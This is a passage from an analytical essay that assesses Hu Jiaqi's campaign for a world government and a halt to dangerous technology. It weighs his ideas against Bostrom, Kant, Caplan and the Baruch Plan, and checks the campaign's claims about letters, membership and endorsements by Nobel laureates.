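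### Bostrom's version of the problem

The closest academic counterpart to Hu's argument is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, and writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

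Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Hu makes the same three complaints. But Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he stresses that even if it is, civilisation is not necessarily doomed.

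Bostrom also separates two dangers that Hu treats as one. States may have strong incentives to do something catastrophic, such as striking first in a nuclear crisis, or destruction may become so easy that a lone fanatic can cause it. Merging all states would address the first danger but would not stop the malicious scientist in Hu's own nanorobot scenario. Bostrom thinks the second danger would require extremely effective policing and, in the worst cases, real-time surveillance of everyone. Hu's campaign promises to restrict research permanently but says little about how the world government would catch people who continued it in private.

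A thought experiment in the paper shows how hard that would be. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In his "optimistic scenario", governments close physics departments, but dismissed students work out what the secret must be, and scientists abroad discover it independently. The authorities end up confiscating glass and raiding homes.

Bostrom finds restricting technology, in its general form, an "exceedingly unpromising" solution. He argues that stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic and that success would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He looks instead to policing and global governance. The campaign is therefore mistaken when it complains, in its comparison of the two men on Get News, that his work lacks a fundamental vision for changing global governance.

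Bostrom accepts that both measures carry risks. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter quotes his view that the case for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and notes that he then discusses their downsides. Hu rejects such probabilities, so he has no comparable way to decide how much power the danger justifies.

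### Could anyone escape a bad world government?

Immanuel Kant, who also wanted lasting peace, argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) for a federation of free states rather than a single world monarchy. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" would eventually collapse into anarchy. Under Hu's plan, such a collapse would also end the ban on dangerous research.

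The economist Bryan Caplan fears the opposite, a tyranny that never collapses. On Econlib (2008) he gave a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he argued that totalitarian states tend to weaken when new leaders take over. While free countries exist, a regime must expose its future leaders to them or fall behind, and the exposure weakens their faith in the system. A world government would have no free neighbours. Caplan concluded that movement towards world government is the great political danger, and that people who turn to it to prevent catastrophes may cause a worse one. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", since they would have nowhere else to go.

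Supporters of global governance can fairly reply, as Hughes (2008) did in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, that government carries risks but so does anarchy. If the alternative were certain extinction, even a 5% or 50% chance of tyranny would be worth accepting, and Hu's ranking of survival above everything else commits him to taking that risk. The risk looks much harder to justify if extinction is only possible, or if a looser arrangement could prevent it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work Jebari and Adler review, proposes such an arrangement, in which states would lock up the most destructive weapons under controls that require several separate authorities to agree, without merging into a single state.

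Hu's direct answer, in the campaign's account on Barchart, is that a government without rivals would represent the interests of all humanity. But in his book's passage on justice, he warns that people who control power and resources use them to gain still more, which he blames on human nature. He does not explain why the rulers of the world would be different. Apart from his endorsement of voting, neither that passage nor the campaign's outlines of the remedy describe any check on the government, such as independent courts or a way to remove it.

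### Would states agree to it?

The campaign says the Great Unification "only lacks a shared consensus and determination", but nearly every failed political project has lacked these too. Kaler's review for Foreword Reviews credits the book with "an expansive vision for how nations might unify", but the campaign's letters and releases discuss this only in general terms. In Get News' *The Contemporary Relevance of Hu Jiaqi's Saving Humanity* (2026), the campaign mentions a path "from regional collaboration to global governance" and sees it taking shape in talks among the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, Russia and India. These governments guard their sovereignty closely, so their talks are weak evidence that they will give it up.

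Jebari and Adler offer Hu better support than his own campaign does. They argue that a "world system of governance", which might be a world state or just a tight union of countries, would reduce the risk of extinction by preventing great-power wars and arms races and making cooperation easier. They also review theories that such a system is likely to emerge. Alexander Wendt, for example, expects a world state within about 200 years, because people and nations want a secure right to recognition that only a common authority can enforce. Others point to the growth of trade from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022.

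Even if Wendt is right, his world state might come too late for Hu's timescale. The political scientist John Mearsheimer doubts that it will come at all. He argues that states without a protector above them must seek power to survive, and will not submit peacefully to institutions that stronger states use as tools. Jebari and Adler do not try to refute this argument, though they note that liberal scholars dispute it.

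The nearest historical test is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines onwards. The authority would inspect every country and punish violators, and no state could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

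Conditions were in some ways as good as they are ever likely to be. The plan concerned a single technology that only one country possessed, and everyone had seen what two bombs could do a year earlier. It failed because each side feared stopping first, as in the payoff table. Hu could take this as proof that rival states can't control a dangerous technology, but a merger would require the same states to give up everything at once, which makes it harder to settle who disarms first. Partial agreements have achieved more. Bostrom gives international treaties some of the credit for keeping the number of states with nuclear weapons to nine.

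### What a halt would give up

Hu argues that a halt would not make people poor, because the world would share its technology and save money on armies and borders. This is a reasonable answer about poverty, but it leaves out cures that nobody has found yet. If the world had halted technology when Hu first wrote to its leaders in 2007, it would have faced Covid-19 without the messenger-RNA vaccines that regulators first authorised in 2020.

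Existing technology would also become less effective if research stopped. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, and crop diseases evolve to overcome the varieties farmers plant, so scientists have to keep working just to maintain current protection. Hu could permit that work as safe, but drug and vaccine research uses the same biology that he wants to seal away because it could be used to engineer plagues.

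Defences against natural disasters pose a deeper problem, because Hu himself chose a billion-year horizon. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so about ten should hit it in a billion years. In 2022 NASA nudged a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, but nobody can yet deflect one as large as the dinosaur-killing asteroid.

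In the short run, the comparison favours Hu. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six overall, but at only about one in 10,000 from natural causes, so a hundred-year pause would give up little protection against natural threats. But under a permanent halt, nobody could develop new defences. If the natural risk therefore stayed at Ord's figure, humanity would have about a 2% chance of lasting another four million years, which Hu considers too short a period to plan for.

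## The letters, the supporters and the response

Public awakening is the first step in Hu's plan, and he has pursued it mainly by writing open letters to world leaders. According to the campaign's account on Barchart, he posted the first in January 2007 to the leaders of 25 major countries and the UN Secretary-General. He also sent a duplicate of each letter to the country's embassy in China, or to the UN's office there, in case the original got lost. He has since sent eleven more open letters, most of them to a much wider group of recipients.

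| Letter | Date | Addressed to | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | January 2007 | 25 national leaders and the UN Secretary-General | Chinese edition of *Saving Humanity* |
| 2nd | 2009 | Leaders of China and the United States | Not stated |
| 3rd | 2013 | Leaders of the major powers | Not stated |
| 4th | April 2019 | All national leaders, the UN, scientists, media figures | English edition of the book |
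| 6th | About 2021 | The same groups, plus entrepreneurs | A century of the robot as an idea |
| 8th | 20 April 2023 | As for the 6th | A call to pause large AI experiments |
| 9th | 20 June 2023 | As for the 6th | AI experts' statement on extinction risk |
| 12th | 10 December 2025 | As for the 6th | The spread of generative AI |

The dates of the second and third letters come from a campaign profile on Barchart. The campaign's histories of the series give no dates for the fifth, seventh, tenth or eleventh letters.

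Hu wrote both of his 2023 letters after other people's warnings had made the news. In the eighth letter, he asked why political leaders were so indifferent when entrepreneurs and scientists had shown "such a high sense of responsibility", and said he no longer wanted to plead. He pleaded with leaders again in the ninth letter two months later, writing, "Please! Our leaders, can you have a sense of crisis?!"

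The campaign still counted twelve letters in Humanitas Ark's July release, *Hu Jiaqi Welcomes Nobel Laureate Eric Maskin as Special Advisor* (2026), and there is no sign of a thirteenth since.

### Counting to a million

The campaign says it sent about one million copies, but its breakdowns differ. Get News' *From Paper Letters to the Digital Wave* (2026) lists 850,000 emails and 150,000 paper letters, along with more than 10,000 copies of the book. On Barchart, the campaign gives the same number of emails but 250,000 paper letters, which would total 1.1 million. Get News' *Letters as Torches* (2025) also gives 250,000 paper letters, but lists 20,000 books.

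The total is also hard to reconcile with the individual mailings. The first three letters went to a handful of people, so the other nine must account for nearly all of it. The twelfth went to 110,000 recipients, according to Get News' *Hu Jiaqi Sends the 12th Open Letter to Leaders of Mankind*. That leaves about 890,000 for the eight before it, or about 111,000 each. But on Barchart, the campaign says those mailings went to "tens of thousands" and the number grew to 110,000 only with the twelfth. Even if each of the eight had gone to 99,000 people, the total would be about 900,000. Hu sent many letters more than once, so the campaign may be counting repeat attempts.

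Many of Hu's letters never arrived. According to the campaign's own accounts on Barchart, envelopes came back stamped "Address Unknown" or "Recipient Refused" and piled up in his study, and spam filters blocked his bulk emails. Hu looked up new addresses and posted the letters again. He split the emails into smaller batches, tried other channels and asked friends travelling abroad to post letters locally. Printing and postage became so expensive that he stopped enclosing the book, and he distributed the twelfth letter by email and through websites.

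The campaign says on Get News that one advantage of email is "traceable feedback". But it does not report how many of the 110,000 messages arrived or how many people opened them, so readers can judge Hu's effort from the million figure but can learn very little from it about how many people he has reached.

### SHAO's activities and its supporters

Hu usually says he started SHAO in 2018, but in his sixth letter, *Written on the 100th Anniversary of Birth of the Robot Concept*, he says he "officially registered and established" it on 1 November 2019. Perhaps he announced it in 2018 and registered it in 2019. He does not say where he registered it.

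Most of the activity the campaign reports is publicity for Hu's ideas, but the organisation has also backed other people's appeals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit group concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. According to DP Tribune, Hu called on "millions of SHAO members" and his own fans, across 254 countries and regions, to support it. The proposed pause was temporary and covered only one kind of research, so it was far more limited than Hu's own aim.

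His appeal also gives a rough check on the membership figure. The pause letter eventually drew a little over 30,000 signatures worldwide. Even if SHAO had only two million members and every signature came from one of them, fewer than 2% of its members would have signed. Hu asked for support and solidarity rather than specifically for signatures, so the comparison is not decisive, but it suggests that most of the millions were not people who act when he asks them to.

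The claimed number had grown to over 13 million by December 2025, and by June 2026 Hmedium was reporting more than 14 million, which is more than the population of Belgium. The campaign refers variously to "members", "fans" and "supporters", and mmminimal's *Hu Jiaqi* gives a combined figure of "13 million members and supporters". The ninth letter ends with a web page and an email address for people who want to join. But the campaign does not explain whether people must join to be counted as supporters, or need only follow an account or receive a message. It also cites no outside audit of the number.

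The campaign says its supporters come from 255 "countries and regions". The United Nations has 193 member states and two observers. The standard international list of country codes, which counts territories separately, has 249 entries, including some places with no permanent inhabitants, such as Bouvet Island in the South Atlantic. The campaign may have taken its figure from one of the longer lists used in some software, which add entries for places such as Kosovo and Ascension Island. Even so, to have supporters in all 255 places, it would need some on uninhabited islands.

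For comparison, the Future of Life Institute reported 134,015 signatories in September 2026 for its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Online signatures can be faked, but each one represents somebody's agreement to a particular text. Humanitas Ark claims roughly a hundred times as many supporters for a much more radical programme, but does not explain what they agreed to.

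### What the ambassadors endorsed

According to *Hu Jiaqi Received Letters and Calls from Ambassadors and Scientists* (hujiaqi12, 2019), a post on a blog that promotes Hu, his first three letters got no response, but his fourth got several. On 23 May 2019, Slovakia's ambassador to China called to say that the letter and book had shocked him, and asked for two more copies, for himself and his prime minister. The next day, Guyana's ambassador wrote to thank Hu and praise his research. The embassies of Mexico, Sri Lanka and Rwanda also responded, as did the heads of the University of Manchester and City University of Hong Kong.

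Hu had asked the ambassadors to pass the package on to their governments, so some of these replies may have been ordinary diplomatic courtesy. The Slovak ambassador, though, asked for extra copies, which suggests real curiosity. Even by the campaign's own account, none of them endorsed a world government or a halt to technology.

In one account on Barchart, the campaign quotes Guyana's ambassador as writing that Hu's research would "enlighten the benighted", and in another that Hu's message was "deafeningly resonant". Both phrases look like translations of the same Chinese idiom, about a sound loud enough to rouse the deaf. English is Guyana's official language, so the ambassador probably used different words.

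Gregory Winter, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who was then Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, replied to Hu on 8 May 2019. According to *The Famous Anthropologist Hu Jiaqi Gets a Reply from Sir Gregory Winter* (hujiaqi12, 2019), he thanked Hu and said he expected to read the book. He had evidently not read it yet. The later account on Barchart goes further, describing Winter as one of several scholars who "engaged in deep discussions" with Hu and expressed "strong agreement", but the campaign quotes nothing from him to support this.

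About two years after the 2019 replies, Hu wrote in his sixth letter that all his previous letters had been "like a stone sunk into the sea". In the twelfth, *Stop the Generative AI Arms Race Before It Stops Us*, he told leaders that Nobel laureates had "voiced support" in response to his letters and that corporations had "proactively engaged in regulation". Companies had many other reasons to take up AI regulation by 2025, and Hu names no company that did so because of him.

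### What the laureates endorsed

The sixth letter brought the most substantial written reply, from Jacques Dubochet, the Swiss chemist whose proposal for UN supervision Hu rejected. The campaign quotes him in *Hu Jiaqi, the Founder of SHAO, Replied Nobel Prize Winner*. "Science is knowledge and the problem is not about knowledge", he wrote, "but what we do with it." He expected UN supervision to end patents, since nobody could then exploit knowledge for private gain. He also questioned Elon Musk's plan to colonise Mars.

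Dubochet's proposal covered the development of technology as well as its use, which would mean restricting some development, so DP Tribune could reasonably describe him as agreeing that it should be restricted "to some extent". The later profile on Barchart omits that qualification and describes him as agreeing with Hu's "core proposition" that "technological development must be restricted". But the two men disagreed on the central issue. Dubochet thought knowledge was harmless and its use was the problem, while Hu wants to seal away dangerous theories because he thinks people will never use knowledge safely.

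The DP Tribune release also describes Dubochet as Hu's first supporter "with great influence" in more than 40 years. If so, the campaign did not at the time regard Winter, the university heads or the ambassadors who had replied in 2019 as supporters.

In 2026 Hu began inviting Nobel laureates to Beijing. On 27 March he met the first, Michael Levitt, a Stanford professor who won the chemistry prize for work on computer models of molecules. According to *Hu Jiaqi, Chairman of Humanitas Ark, in Dialogue with Nobel Laureate*, Levitt agreed with many of Hu's views and spoke highly of his proposed stopping point for technology. He also asked Hu twice what well-being is and how people can attain it. The campaign does not quote Levitt directly, and it does not identify any differences under the heading "Seeking Common Ground While Preserving Differences".

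Barry Barish, who shared the 2017 physics prize for the detection of gravitational waves, visited Hu's office in April. He left the warmest message of the series, which the campaign reproduces in Hmedium's *Hu Jiaqi, Founder of Humanitas Ark, Holds Academic Symposium* (2026). "The dangers you present are real", he wrote, adding that he hoped mankind could "follow your lead". The message clearly endorses Hu's warning. "Follow your lead" might also endorse his remedy, but the message mentions neither a world government nor a halt.

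Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for experiments on graphene, visited on 22 May. In Hmedium's *Hu Jiaqi Holds Academic Exchange with Konstantin Novoselov* (2026), the campaign reports "a broad consensus on many points" and says that he repeatedly asked to read Hu's books carefully, which suggests that he had not yet done so. The campaign does not quote what he wrote in the guestbook. The latest visitor was Morten Meldal of the University of Copenhagen, a 2022 chemistry laureate. He and Hu met on 8 November to discuss technological risks and humanity's long-term future, according to Hmedium (2026).

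Eric Maskin, a Harvard economist and 2007 laureate, has gone furthest in working with the campaign. After their meeting on 15 June, he wrote to Hu that there was "an urgent need to regulate powerful technologies - especially AI", to protect humanity from extinction. He added that he would be happy to join Hu "in trying to make that happen". He offered to help only with regulation. His note, which Hmedium prints in full, contains nothing about merging nations or stopping technology in general, and many people who oppose both could agree with it.

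The following month, Humanitas Ark announced that Maskin had accepted a three-year appointment as special advisor. He is to guide the organisation's strategy, use his reputation to help promote it internationally, and connect it with other scholars and institutions. The announcement includes a statement from Hu, but the only words from Maskin are those he had written in June. It does not specify whether the post is paid.

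Maskin's speciality suits the regulation he wrote about better than it suits Hu's remedy. He won his prize for mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that produce the result the designer wants even when people pursue their own interests and keep some information to themselves. Designing a treaty between rival states is that kind of problem, but Hu thinks the states themselves must be abolished.

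There is little reason to doubt that these meetings took place, since the releases on the first four link to videos. But searches for the meetings found only the campaign's own releases, so there is no outside confirmation of what the laureates agreed with or how Maskin sees his role. Laureates may have mentioned the meetings on their own pages or in interviews that the searches missed.

### How the publicity travels

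Paid distributors such as Newsfile, GlobeNewswire and MarketersMEDIA send the releases to partner news sites, which often publish them automatically. For example, MarketersMEDIA distributed the release about Levitt's visit on 1 April 2026, and it appeared on Ohsem.me and the *Manchester Times* site. A second account of the visit, Get News' *Nobel Laureate Michael Levitt Meets Hu Jiaqi in Beijing* (2026), ran on the *Observer-Reporter*'s site with a notice calling it "third-party content" whose accuracy the site did not guarantee.

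Hmedium, the named source of several of the releases, publishes promotional material for many clients. In autumn 2026 it also announced a brewing-equipment exhibition in Shanghai and a delivery of electric cars to the government of Antigua and Barbuda.

Several releases list an outside organisation as the media contact. Besides the polymer institute in Dresden and the fund in Azerbaijan, these include the Flight Safety Foundation, which works on aviation safety and is listed on the Barchart account of the 52 packages. The Get News release announcing the twelfth letter lists the Blue Action Fund, which funds marine conservation. Others list Johanniter International (a network of aid organisations), the Bioscience Resource Project and Archive Global. *Letters as Torches* lists the ZEIT-Stiftung, a Hamburg foundation, but gives its location as Malmö, Sweden.

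The campaign does not explain these entries or quote anyone from these organisations. The entries are not evidence that any of the organisations supports Hu or knows about the releases. The releases about his meetings with laureates mostly give the campaign's own contacts instead, under the name of Humanitas Ark or the Humanity Issues Research Institute.

### Independent coverage

Very little independent writing about Hu is easy to find beyond Kaler's paid-for review and the two Chinese notices of 2007. News searches for Hu's name bring up the Hmedium release about Maskin, copied on the German financial site FinanzNachrichten, but no reporting by a journalist.

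A Chinese-language web search finds no press reports either, including about the 2019 letter. Old Chinese newspaper items, like the one in the *Beijing Evening News*, can be hard to find online, so there may have been more coverage at the time. News searches also can't show whether scholars have cited Hu or people have debated him on forums.

Meanwhile, the idea that technology might kill everyone has become front-page news. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 and Hubinger's public support for Coxon's warning drew wide attention, including on the Chinese site Huxiu, so readers in China were evidently interested in the subject. But Coxon and Hubinger had worked inside a leading AI company, and a journalist has more reason to follow up an insider's warning than an email sent to 110,000 people.

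China's leaders have also begun to speak about the danger. On 8 July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) by Trivium China, a firm that tracks Chinese policy. The phrase is common, so it is no sign that Xi has read Hu, who has used it about technology for years. In September Beijing dismissed calls to slow AI development as fear-mongering. Since 2007 Hu has been asking China's leaders for much more than a slowdown in one field.
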